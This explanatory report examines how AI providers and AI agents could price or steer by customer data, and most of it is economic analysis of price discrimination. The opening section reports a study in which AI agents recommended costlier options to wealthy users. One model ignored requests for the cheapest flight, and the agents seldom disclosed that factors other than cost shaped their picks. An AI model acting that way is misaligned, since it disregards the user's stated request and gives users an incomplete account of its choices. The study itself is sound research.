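The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two values, such as high net worth or financial trouble. Each agent chose from the same list of 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, costing $91 to $883, or from 200 health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The user's request, which might mention a meeting in Chicago, gave no clue to their wealth. The agent could look up the user's traits or, in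 other versions, read their emails. It then recommended five options.

The researchers measured the gap

Δ = (average price recommended to wealthy users) − (average price recommended to poor users).

Prices were the same for everyone, so a gap could arise only from what the agent recommended. Eight of the 13 models tended to recommend more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where their results were reliable. The table gives the gaps for the three models that the researchers examined most closely. The last column covers only the trials in which the user asked for the cheapest flight.

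| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

The gaps in the first two columns may have an innocent explanation. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a good human travel agent might suggest one. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that these gaps alone don't show that anyone was worse off.

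The results in the last column are harder to excuse, because an agent that recommends expensive flights to someone who asked for the cheapest is not following the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The other two models mostly followed the request, and their gaps of about $20 between the two groups are small compared with the range of fares. The models' responses seldom mentioned that anything other than cost had affected the recommendation.

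The steering was mostly towards more expensive options. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, agents with access to personal information recommended flights costing $85 more to wealthy users and $51 less to poor ones. They recommended insurance costing $172 a month more to wealthy users and $14 less to poor ones, though the $14 difference is within the margin of error.

Agents could also infer wealth from emails. When they could read the whole inbox but not the profile, the gap on flights was about a third as large, on average. The gap was sometimes larger when the agent could open only a few emails. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 after two emails and $59 with the full inbox, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that a model limited to two emails reads the financial ones and has no other emails to dilute them. When agents saw only subject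 lines, none of the 13 models had a significant gap.

Hiding the financial part of the profile nearly eliminated the gap on flights. Hiding other traits did not, and sometimes widened the gap. When employment data was hidden, GPT-5.5's gap on insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial data it still had. A user who hid their job to protect their privacy could therefore have been steered more.

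The experiment was limited because its users and catalogues were artificial, each user was either plainly rich or plainly poor, and nobody bought anything. Each trial was a single request, so the results may not hold in a long conversation where the user can object. Newer models from the same companies may also behave differently.

These agents had no instructions to make money from their users and no advertisers to please. An operator could therefore keep every promise about advertising and still offer an assistant that steers wealthy people towards expensive products. Giving the agent a maximum price worked better than asking for the cheapest option, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the user then has to state a budget, which is safe only if the assistant does not pass it on to the seller.

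## Do AI providers charge customers differently because of how they use the service?

AI providers charge very different amounts for similar work, mostly because customers choose different products and commit to spending different amounts. The published rates for a given model apply to every account. How a customer uses the service affects the price in fewer ways, but in at least one case a bill depended on words in the customer's files.

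### What decides the price

The table sorts the main pricing practices by degree of price discrimination. Providers don't publish their costs, so the last column gives the degree that would apply if the price difference exceeded the cost difference.

| Practice | What decides the price | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Model tiers | Which model the customer picks | Second |
| Batch and fast modes | How long the customer will wait | Second |
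| Cached input | Whether a request repeats recent text | Second, but mostly a cost saving |
| Subscription or API | Whether the customer prefers a flat fee | Second |
| Regional plans | The customer's country | Third |
| Volume commitments | How much the customer promises to spend | Second |
| Negotiated contracts | Bargaining | Anywhere up to first |
| Charging by outcome | Whether the work succeeded | Second, though bills follow value more closely |

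Anthropic charges 80 times as much for input to Fable 5.2 as for input to Haiku 5.5. Larger models cost more to run, but outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much.

Claude Pro costs $20 a month, so a subscriber who uses it to run a job five times pays $4 a run, while one who runs it 100 times, if the plan's limits allow that, pays 20 cents. If the same job costs 50 cents on Opus 5.5 through the API, the subscription is cheaper only for someone who runs it more than 40 times a month. Larger organisations can pay a fixed fee plus a price per unit, which economists call a two-part tariff. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, the self-service Enterprise plan costs from $20 per seat a month, with at least 20 seats, and charges all usage at API rates.

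Regional plans are the clearest case of third-degree price discrimination, and they require the provider to know only the customer's country. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, then about $4.60, and charged $8 a month when it brought the plan to the United States in January 2026.

Charging by outcome has gone furthest among companies that build products on top of models. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a charge of 99 cents for each enquiry its AI agent resolves. Every customer pays the same per result, but the bill depends on how many enquiries the agent resolves instead of how many tokens it uses. To charge this way, a model provider would need to know more about its customers than it does now. For example, to charge the imaginary claims start-up for each draft that a clerk approved unchanged, Anthropic would have to learn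 what the clerk did with the draft.

### Meta's price for privacy

Meta sells its coding model Muse Spark 1.3 under two names. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page labels one "Used to improve our products" and the other "Not used to improve our products".

| Price per million tokens | Standard | Contributor | Standard price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $0.10 | 12.5 |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 | 75 |
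| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 | 21 |

According to Meta's *Models* page, both tiers of the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2, use the same trained parameters. Contributors pay less in return for letting Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. The label on the newer price list is broader, since a company can improve its products in ways other than training models.

The claims start-up, with 20,000 requests a day, would pay $125.50 a day on the standard tier before any cache discount and $9.20 as a contributor. Withholding its data from Meta would cost it about $42,000 a year, or 0.58 cents per claim. The contributor discount is far larger than the 1% that OpenRouter gave for usage records. But the start-up might not be able to accept it, because the claims contain details of other people's accidents and medical bills, and its insurers may forbid it to share them.

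The gap doesn't show how much Meta thinks the data is worth. Meta promotes the tier for prototypes, tests and experiments, and many developers who use it for these purposes would never pay $1.25. Meta loses no full-price sales by charging them ten cents, and it may earn a little if that covers the cost of serving them. The training condition also keeps other customers from taking the discount. A bank that could easily pay the standard price will not hand over its documents to save money, just as a company with impatient users won't wait for a batch job.

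So Meta may be buying data, discriminating on price, or both. Either way, the contributor tier is second-degree discrimination, because anyone may choose it and Meta doesn't need to know anything about a customer beforehand. Meta does learn a little from the choice, since a customer who stays on the standard tier either puts a high value on confidentiality or has contracts that require it to stay there.

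### How customers sort themselves

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out what pricing menu a seller with no rivals should offer. In the model, more tokens improve an answer, with diminishing returns. Each customer has many tasks and knows how much a good answer is worth on each one. The seller knows how these values vary across the population but not the values of any particular customer.

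That sounds like an impossible amount to find out, since every customer has a different list of tasks. Under the functional form they use, however, the whole list reduces to a single number. For a customer with *s* tasks that are each worth *w*, the number is

θ = *w* × *s*^(1 − α − β),

where α and β measure how strongly input and output tokens improve the answers. If α and β add up to one half, a law firm that values each task twice as highly as a marketing agency, but has a quarter as many tasks, has the same θ. The two firms get the same total benefit and use the same number of tokens when the allocation is efficient. The seller can offer them the same plan without knowing which one is the law firm.

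A small example shows how a provider can use a menu of plans in place of data on individual customers. Suppose a provider has one light customer and one heavy customer. A monthly token budget that costs the provider *b* dollars to supply is worth 10√*b* dollars to the light customer and 12√*b* dollars to the heavy one.

| Pricing | Light customer | Heavy customer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider knows which is which | $25 of tokens for $50 | $36 of tokens for $72 | $61 |
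| Best menu, open to both | $16 of tokens for $40 | $36 of tokens for $64 | $52 |
| Best single price per token | $6.25 of tokens for $12.50 | $9 of tokens for $18 | $15.25 |

If the provider offered both plans in the first row to everyone, the heavy customer would choose the light plan, which it values at $60, and gain $10. To prevent this, the provider makes the light plan smaller and cuts the price of the heavy plan. The heavy customer then gains $8 from either plan, so any further discount on the heavy plan will make it choose that one.

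With the menu, the provider earns 85% of what it could earn by knowing each customer's willingness to pay. Perfect individual data would add $9, much less than the provider gains by switching from a single token price to a menu. Because the provider lacks that data, the light customer gets $16 of tokens when $25 would be efficient.

The original version of the paper implements the best menu with two-part tariffs, much like Anthropic's seat fees plus usage charges. In a March 2026 revision, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann and colleagues describe contracts like those in the example, in which a customer commits to a budget and spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost. They see similar contracts in plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and extend the analysis to a seller facing open-source competitors.

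The argument weakens the case for personalised pricing, but the seller still has to know how many customers of each kind there are, and usage records are a good way to find out. Customers also have to know their own needs, and a company running its first AI agents may not.

In some cases, a menu of plans can also capture all of the customers' surplus. Suppose a software company would pay $100 for coding help and $10 for contract review, and a law firm would pay the reverse. If the provider sold a coding plan and a legal plan at $100 each, neither customer would keep any surplus or want the other's plan. This only works if the provider can stop the law firm from reviewing contracts on the coding plan. The provider can set these prices without data on individual customers, but enforcing the limits on each plan requires monitoring what each customer does.

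### When a commit history changed the bill

Claude subscribers can use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within the limits of their flat-fee plans. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting them use those plans through outside coding agents and began charging extra for that use at API rates. A flat fee is profitable if many subscribers stay well under their limits, which is less likely when an outside agent can work around the clock. The policy also favours Anthropic's own tool over its competitors', which raises a separate question about cutting off rivals.

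To enforce the rule, Anthropic had to work out which program had sent each request. Later in April, users found that they were being billed extra in Claude Code itself when certain words appeared in their commit history, the log of short notes that developers write when they save changes to their code. Claude Code sends recent notes to the model with the user's request to show it what has changed. Anthropic's check for outside tools evidently took words in the notes as a sign that one of those tools was running. One trigger was reportedly HERMES.md, a file name associated with an outside agent called Hermes, so a developer who had only mentioned the file in a note could be mistaken for someone running Hermes.

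These users went from paying nothing extra for a request to paying the full API rate. At current prices, 100 of the 50-cent Opus jobs would have added $50 to the cost of a subscription that was supposed to cover them. Anthropic reportedly blamed an overactive check, corrected it and offered refunds.

Anthropic's check based charges on how customers appeared to use the service, not on their willingness to pay. It did not measure a developer's wealth, workload or dependence on Claude, and everyone it flagged paid the same public API rates. A student with the wrong file name would pay extra, while a company willing to pay $1,000 a month would stay on its flat fee if its notes contained no suspicious words.

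Even so, the episode is more relevant to personalised pricing than an ordinary billing mistake would be. Words in customer content, not usage metadata, changed the charge without a salesperson deciding anything. A system that can sort requests into "our tool" and "someone else's tool" could in principle sort them into "legal work" and "homework" and charge different rates for each. It would also make similar mistakes, which customers would struggle to spot because a developer has no reason to suspect that a note about a file affects the bill.

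Anthropic also classifies customers' behaviour on a larger scale. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Different bills at the same list price

Two customers who send the same amount of text can pay different amounts under the same price list. Caching is the most visible reason. On Meta's standard tier, one of the start-up's requests costs 0.63 cents with nothing cached and 0.30 cents if 3,000 of its 4,000 input tokens are already in the cache. A company whose requests arrive too far apart to reuse the cache therefore pays about twice as much for the same requests.

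Most of that difference probably reflects cost. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, ran a small open-weight model on a laptop graphics card. At a length of 65,536 tokens, a cached request cost 237 times less than a fresh one and took 0.2 seconds instead of 48. Meta discounts cached input by 88%, a much smaller reduction. The comparison is rough, because a data centre has different costs from a laptop and also has to pay for the memory that holds the cache. But it suggests that customers with repetitive requests may be among the most profitable, despite their discounts.

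#### Token counts

The number of tokens in a text depends on how the provider's software splits it, so moving to one of Anthropic's newer models can raise a customer's bill even if the price per token is the same. Text in many languages other than English also splits into more tokens, so a company writing in Burmese can pay more than one writing in English for the same letter.

Customers usually have to trust the provider's token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for all four, although the customer receives the same word.

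One remedy is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, because the four-token version would look implausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that under this rule a provider cannot expect to find the longest plausible split efficiently. But they also designed a shortcut that finds longer splits, and in experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models it could earn a provider more than it cost to run. They conclude that the incentive to overcount disappears only if the price is proportional to the number of characters. Their work shows that providers have a motive to overcount, but it gives no evidence that any provider has done so.

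#### Reasoning length

Many models produce reasoning tokens before they answer, and API customers pay for those too. The provider chooses how much reasoning a request gets unless the customer changes the setting. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model the chance of a correct answer after *r* reasoning tokens as

*D* + *A*(1 − e^(−*br*)),

where *D* is the accuracy without reasoning, *A* the most that reasoning can add and *b* how quickly the gains run out.

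Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to a customer, *A* = 0.3, *b* = 0.002, the price is $40 per million tokens and waiting costs nothing. The customer's best choice is about 1,350 reasoning tokens, which cost 5.4 cents. If the provider sets the default at 3,000, the reasoning costs 12 cents and accuracy rises by two percentage points, worth 2 cents. The customer loses nearly 5 cents compared with the best choice, and will keep the default only if not having to change the setting is worth at least that much.

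Gundogan and colleagues show in general that a default changes the outcome only when customers value the convenience of leaving it alone. A software company that sends 20,000 requests a day can change the setting once and save on all of them, so a long default is unlikely to keep costing it much. Someone who uses the API for a few jobs a month may never look at the setting. In that respect a default resembles second-degree price discrimination, with customers sorted by how closely they watch their bills. The model has a single typical customer, and the experiments covered two small open-weight models, so how much real defaults cost customers is still unknown.

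#### Model routing

A provider can also change which model answers a customer's questions. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has used a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. Subscribers pay the same fee either way, so someone whose questions mostly go to the fast model gets less computing for their money. API customers' bills could be hard to predict if a router chose the model and they paid that model's rate.

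Hidden substitution, in which a provider charges for an expensive model but answers with a cheaper one, would be more serious. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite other researchers' methods for auditing this and for detecting providers that pad their hidden reasoning with extra tokens. They also cite a proposal to pay providers according to performance, which would make substitution less profitable if the cheaper model gave worse answers. If a provider used any of these hidden changes only on customers it thought would not notice, this would be a form of personalised pricing that would not appear on any price list.

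### What the largest customers pay

Some customers negotiate individual prices, and the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing gives some idea of how much money these contracts may involve. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the 12 months to September 30, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. According to Sacra, the 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the same period supplied 74% of revenue, averaging $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers averaged about $230.

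A sales team can negotiate individually with 11,900 customers, but not with 40 million. Some of the large customers also have a lot of bargaining power. The five biggest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, though none accounted for more than 10%.

Anthropic doesn't publish the discounts in the multi-year deals that Kahn and Herrera describe. The consultancy Addepto's *LLM pricing models compared* puts the discount at 30–40% or more for companies that commit above $1 million to $5 million a year, but this is a vendor's rule of thumb rather than a record of actual contracts.

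These commitments are still small compared with Anthropic's sales. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier, while sales in the third quarter alone were about $17 billion. Most large customers seem to prefer to pay more per token and stay free to leave.

Customers may have a good reason to prefer a percentage discount to a fixed price per token, because list prices keep falling. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A customer who locked in a price 30% below the list price would be paying more than the list price once it fell by half. A contract for 30% off the current list price avoids this, and the minimum spend buys more tokens after every cut.

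A committed-spend discount that any customer could get by making the same commitment is second-degree price discrimination, as in the menus of Bergemann and colleagues. Negotiation allows something closer to first-degree discrimination. Two companies that commit the same amount may get different rates because one has a serious offer from a rival and the other has built its whole product around Claude. Usage data could help the provider guess which company is in which position.

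None of these practices is a documented case of an AI provider setting a customer's individual price from that customer's usage data. The Claude Code charges came closest, but Anthropic was applying public rates to requests it had misclassified. Individual pricing of this kind would most likely appear in private contracts, but customers rarely see each other's terms, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen there. Convincing evidence would be a provider's internal pricing rules, or contracts in which customers with the same volume and commitment paid different rates that tracked their past usage.

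## Who gains and who loses from individual pricing, and what limits it?

If an AI provider started setting individual prices from usage data, its customers as a group would not necessarily lose. In the earlier example, four groups valued a service at $100, $60, $40 and $20, and a single price of $60 earned the provider $100 and left buyers a surplus of $40. That surplus could fall to zero or rise to $80, depending on how the provider's information divides the buyers. Competition can also limit what the provider charges, because even a provider with good data on its customers may have to undercut a rival.

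### One seller with information

In 2015, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris worked out every combination of profit and consumer surplus that a single seller can reach by dividing its customers into markets and charging the most profitable price in each. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, restates their theorem. Three limits apply:

- Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody pays more than the service is worth to them.
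- Profit can't fall below what the best single price earns, because the seller could always charge that price in every market.
- Profit and surplus together can't exceed the total value of serving everyone.

Each combination within those limits is possible with some division of the customers. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in a secondary claim of the 2015 paper, but the main result stands.

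In the example, each customer costs $10 to serve, so serving all four groups creates $180 of value. Profit can be anywhere from $100 to $180, and consumer surplus anywhere from zero to $80, as long as they total no more than $180.

Suppose the provider can only tell large companies from small ones, which puts the $100 and $60 groups in one market and the $40 and $20 groups in another. In the first market it charges $60 and earns $100, since a price of $100 would earn only $90. In the second it charges $40 and earns $30. Profit rises to $130 and consumer surplus stays at $40, all of which goes to the $100 group. The $40 group can now buy, but it pays the full amount the service is worth to it, and the $20 group still does not buy.

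Dividing the customers without splitting any of the four groups gives buyers at most $40. Reaching $80 requires mixing customers from different groups in exact proportions. The table shows one way to do this with 30 customers in each group, where the best single price would earn the seller $3,000.

| Market | $100 group | $60 group | $40 group | $20 group | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
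| A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 30 | $20 | $450 | $680 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 24 | 0 | $40 | $1,800 | $1,520 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $60 | $750 | $200 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | | $3,000 | $2,400 |

In market A, the provider would earn $450 at any of the four prices, so it has no reason to charge more than $20. With one more $100 customer, it would raise the price to $100. Market B has a similar tie between $40, $60 and $100. If the provider charged $100 in both markets, its profit would be the same but buyers' surplus would fall from $2,400 to $200.

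A provider that could identify each customer's value would charge each customer that full value and keep the whole $180 per set of four, rather than choose this arrangement. Buyers can expect the good outcome only if someone else controls what the seller learns, such as a marketplace that passes on some customer data and withholds the rest. AI providers collect usage data themselves, so no one else controls what they learn. ZipRecruiter also used its own data, and its personalized prices left employers as a group worse off than the best single price would have.

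A regulator that wanted to limit the data would struggle to choose a target, because it rarely knows the demand curve. Tekdir derives a maximum for consumer surplus that a regulator could use if it knew only the highest value any customer places on the service, net of cost. If that value is *v* and the seller earns an average of π per customer, consumer surplus per customer can't exceed π × ln(*v*/π). In the example, *v* is $90 and π is $25 under the best single price, so the maximum is about $32 per customer. The arrangement in the table gives buyers $20.

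Selling models of different quality gives providers a second way to sort customers. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024), in *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation in Multi-Product Markets*, find that when a seller already offers several quality levels and demand is elastic enough relative to costs, no way of dividing customers into groups helps buyers. Estimates of the elasticity of demand for tokens are too rough to show whether this condition holds for AI providers.

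According to *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026), an outsider who doesn't know the demand curve can use market data from before and after a seller starts to price discriminate to set bounds on how much buyers gained or lost. In some cases the data rule out a gain or a loss. Applying this method to AI providers would require the prices in their private contracts.

### Two sellers with information

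When sellers compete, individual pricing can leave them worse off. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two sellers with customers spread out between them, and Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, give a simple version. Suppose customers are spaced evenly along a line, with provider A at the left end and provider B at the right end. A customer's position represents its taste. A customer at the left end gets $100 a month more value from A's model than from B's, one at the right end gets $100 more from B's, and one in the middle values them equally. A customer a fraction *x* of the way from left to right therefore gets 100(1 − 2*x*) dollars a month more from A. Everyone buys from one of the two, and serving them costs nothing.

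First suppose each provider charges a single price, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>. The customer who is indifferent between them sits at

*x* = ½ + (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/200,

and A serves everyone to the left. If A raises its price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more from that share *x* of the market but loses 1/200 of the market, which was paying *p*<sub>A</sub>. The gain and loss balance when *x* = *p*<sub>A</sub>/200. Two identical providers split the market equally, so *x* is ½ and both charge $100. Each earns $50 per customer in the market.

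Now suppose both providers know every customer's position. A customer at *x* = 0.2 gets $60 more value from A. B would cut its price to zero to win that customer, so A can charge at most $60. A's prices fall from $100 at its own end to zero in the middle, averaging $50 over half the market, for a profit of $25. Each provider's profit has halved, and no customer pays more than before.

Both providers would be better off if neither used the data, but each gains by using it. Suppose only A has data and B must announce a single price first. A can charge each customer B's price plus the extra value the customer gets from A, and it keeps the customer as long as that total is above zero. B does best by charging $50, but it then keeps only the quarter of the market nearest to it.

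| Who prices individually | A's profit | B's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| Only A | $56.25 | $12.50 | $68.75 |
| Both | $25.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 |

If B has no data, A earns $56.25 by using its own data and $50 by ignoring it. If B has data, A earns $25 by using its own and $12.50 by ignoring it. Thisse and Vives found that individual pricing is the only equilibrium, even though profits may be higher without it.

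When only A has data, the customers who like A most pay up to $150, 50% more than under single prices. For any one customer, the AI market looks more like this case than the one where both sellers have data, because the current provider may have months of usage data while a rival that wants the account has none. The customer can narrow the gap by sharing its usage records with the rival.

In this example, customers as a group still pay less when only A has data than when neither does, but that doesn't hold generally. In simulations with other patterns of taste, Rhodes and Zhou found that customers did worst when only one of two sellers had data, provided costs were low enough that most people bought. Part of the loss came from the informed seller luring customers away from the product that suited them better.

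The result for two informed sellers also depends on nearly everyone buying. When charging everyone the same price would shut out many potential customers, individual pricing can raise profits and hurt buyers even with competition. In one simulation with two sellers, individual pricing raised industry profit once single prices excluded about 11% of customers, and lowered consumer surplus once they excluded about 18%. Under other assumptions about customers' tastes, the thresholds were 15–18% for profit and 24–29% for surplus. Some of the harm falls on customers who value only one seller's product above its cost, because that seller has a monopoly over them. An AI customer is in the same position if only one model can do its task well enough.

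Customers who can't easily leave are another exception. Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, analyses a market where some customers consider only one of two sellers and the rest buy from the cheaper one. Suppose 100 customers would each pay up to $100 a month. Thirty are locked in to each provider and forty shop around. If the providers can't tell them apart, they vary their prices unpredictably, because a high price earns more from locked-in customers and a low one wins the others. On average, locked-in customers pay about $64 and the others about $55. If the providers can tell them apart, locked-in customers pay $100 and competition lowers the others' price to cost.

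Total revenue is $6,000 either way, so the information only moves money from locked-in customers to those who shop around. If customers also use less when the price rises, they lose as a group. Tekdir shows that complete separation is the worst arrangement for customers at any given level of industry profit.

The effect is different if A has all 60 locked-in customers. Without data on who is locked in, A earns $6,000 and B earns $2,400 from customers who shop around. With it, A still earns $6,000 but B earns nothing, so their combined earnings fall from $8,400 to $6,000. Usage data that reveals who is locked in can therefore help buyers as a group while eliminating the smaller provider's profit.

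### Customers who compete with one another

Many AI customers compete with each other, unlike two shoppers who pay different prices for eggs. If two software companies sell to the same insurers and one gets cheaper tokens, it can win business from the other.

Suppose two firms handle insurance claims. Insurers pay a price per claim that starts at $10 and falls by $1 for every million claims the firms handle together. Excluding AI, Firm 1 spends $1 on each claim and Firm 2 spends $2. The firms choose their volumes independently. Only one provider can sell them AI, and it has no costs.

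| | One price | Individual prices |
|---|---|---|
| AI price per claim, Firm 1 | $4.25 | $4.50 |
| AI price per claim, Firm 2 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Claims, Firm 1 | 1.92 million | 1.67 million |
| Claims, Firm 2 | 0.92 million | 1.17 million |
| Price insurers pay | $7.17 | $7.17 |
| Provider's revenue | $12.04 million | $12.17 million |
| Firms' combined profit | $4.51 million | $4.14 million |

The provider charges the more efficient firm more because that firm can afford it. Insurers notice nothing, but 250,000 claims move to the less efficient firm, which spends a dollar more on each. The provider gains $125,000 and the two firms together lose $375,000. Valletti finds in *Input Price Discrimination with Downstream Cournot Competitors* that, under reasonable assumptions, this kind of pricing lowers both consumer surplus and total welfare.

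DeGraba argued in 1990 that individual pricing also discourages firms from becoming more efficient. In the example, every dollar Firm 1 cuts from its own costs raises the price it pays for AI by 50 cents under individual pricing and by 25 cents under a single price.

A large customer might also be able to make the input itself, for instance by running its own model. *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (Katz, 1987) studies a monopoly supplier whose customers differ in this ability. In some plausible cases, discrimination raises prices for all of them. In others it raises some prices and lowers others, and it could be useful if it stops a customer from wastefully building its own supply.

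Most AI customers can also turn to another provider, which reverses the pattern. *Price Discrimination in Input Markets* (Inderst and Valletti, 2006) assumes that a customer can switch suppliers by paying a fixed cost. An efficient firm buys more and can spread that cost over a larger volume, so the supplier has to offer it a lower price. Suppose a rival charges 2 cents per request and moving to it costs $20,000. The claims start-up, with 5 million requests a year, would pay its current provider up to 2.4 cents per request before moving. A competitor with 50 million requests would leave at anything above 2.04 cents.

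The start-up would then pay up to 18% more than its larger competitor for the same request. If the competitor used its advantage to take a fifth of the start-up's business, the start-up would have only 4 million requests to spread the cost over, and its provider could charge up to 2.5 cents. Inderst and Valletti call this a waterbed effect, because lowering one customer's price raises its competitors' prices.

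AI providers' volume discounts fit this pattern better than the monopoly one. The harm they do depends on the share of a customer's costs that goes to AI. An extra 0.4 cents per request hardly matters to a firm that replaces $3 of clerical work with each one. But a company that sells a coding assistant and spends most of its revenue on tokens could become unviable if it paid 18% more.

Economists disagree about whether a ban on unequal prices would help. In a working paper for the FTC, O'Brien finds that price discrimination can lower the price for every buyer when buyers bargain individually and none can credibly threaten to make the input itself. A supplier that must charge everyone the same price has more reason to refuse a discount, because it would have to give that discount to all its customers. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Haucap and Wey argue that the case for a ban is weaker when new firms can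 enter the customers' market, because a ban may keep out relatively inefficient newcomers and leave the established firms with less competition.

### Customers who see it coming

A customer that expects its provider to study its purchases has a reason to look poorer than it is. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after Soviet factory managers who avoided beating their production targets because planners would then raise them.

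Suppose a provider offers one-year contracts to two companies, each of which costs $10 a year to serve. One is willing to pay $100 a year and the other $60. The best single price is $60, which earns a profit of $100 a year, or $200 over two years. If the provider instead asks for $100 in the first year, only the first company accepts. The provider then knows which company will pay more and charges them $100 and $60 in the second year, for a total profit of $230 over the two years.

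The plan fails if the first company thinks ahead. It gets no surplus in either year if it accepts $100, but if it refuses, it gets the $60 price in the second year and a surplus of $40. So it will refuse any first-year price above $60. At $60 both companies accept and the provider learns nothing. With many such pairs of customers, the $100 strategy earns more than the single price only if more than 77% of the high-value companies fail to think ahead.

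Acquisti and Varian found in 2005 that an online shop generally gains nothing by basing prices on purchase history if its customers anticipate how their purchases will affect later prices, unless it also uses the history to give them better service. An AI provider might be able to do that, since a model that remembers a company's past work may serve it better.

Companies employ people to negotiate expensive software contracts, so such foresight seems likely there. But holding back real work is an expensive way to hide demand. The claims start-up gets about $3 of clerical work from a request that costs 2.2 cents, so withholding one request would cost it as much as a 30% price rise on about 450 requests. Moving some traffic to a rival provider just before a renewal would be much cheaper. Neither tactic helps a customer on the public price list, because its usage doesn't affect the price it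 pays.

Some customers may stay off a platform. *The Source of Data Value* (2026) models customers who lose some privacy by sharing data and can avoid this by not joining. When only one seller has bought the data, the customers whose tastes suit that seller best are the ones likely to stay out, because they expect it to charge them the most.

Sellers may also have to give up early profits to earn more later. Miettinen and Stenbacka (2015) compared personalised pricing with simpler pricing based on whether a customer has bought before, in a market with switching costs. Personalised pricing raised profits in the second period, but competition for customers lowered them by the same amount in the first. A generous introductory offer from an AI provider could similarly compensate customers in advance for some of what they lose later.

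### How easily customers can leave

Customers on OpenRouter change models quickly, so a provider that raised prices for them could lose them within weeks. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens, up from about 30% in September, and that none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and by midyear Google had just over 40%.

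Other companies are probably slower to switch than OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups. Microsoft Azure's business customers mostly rely on one model, although a substantial share of those using several sent at least 15% of their traffic to a second. Even on OpenRouter, many people kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price.

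These figures don't measure the cost of switching, and usage data alone can't show whether a customer stays because of that cost or because the model is better. The claims start-up spends about $110,000 a year on Claude Opus 5.5. An open-weight model that is 90% cheaper would save it about $99,000 a year, about five times the assumed $20,000 cost of moving. If it stays, either it considers Opus much better for its work or moving would cost far more than assumed. A provider would want to know which, because only a high switching cost would let it keep raising the price after rivals catch up.

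Open-weight models limit prices most where they do the job well. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then returned to 25% by December as customers adopted new closed models, particularly xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. That December, 14 open-weight models were each hosted by at least ten companies, so their users could change host without changing model. Most closed models had only one seller.

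The number of realistic alternatives also varies by task. On OpenRouter, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, about what two or three equal competitors would produce. Translation was the most concentrated category, at nearly 8,000, yet its customers paid some of the lowest prices. They apparently didn't need to divide their business among competitors to get a low price, perhaps because many cheap models can translate.

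Buying through an aggregator can also protect a customer. If the aggregator sends requests through its own account, the developer sees one large customer and has difficulty linking the usage to a particular company, unless the text itself identifies the company. The customer pays the aggregator's fee of around 5%, gives up any discount it could have negotiated directly, and has to trust the aggregator with its usage data. It still pays the developer's list price for a closed model, so it is protected only from being charged more than everyone else.

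Large customers can negotiate, and their threat to leave is more believable because some of the testing needed to switch providers is the same whether a customer spends $100,000 or $10 million a year. A multi-year contract can weaken their position at the next renewal. By then they may have built more of their software around the model, and a minimum spend will have given them little reason to keep a second provider running. Steadily sending part of their work to another provider, even at a slightly higher cost, would keep the threat credible.

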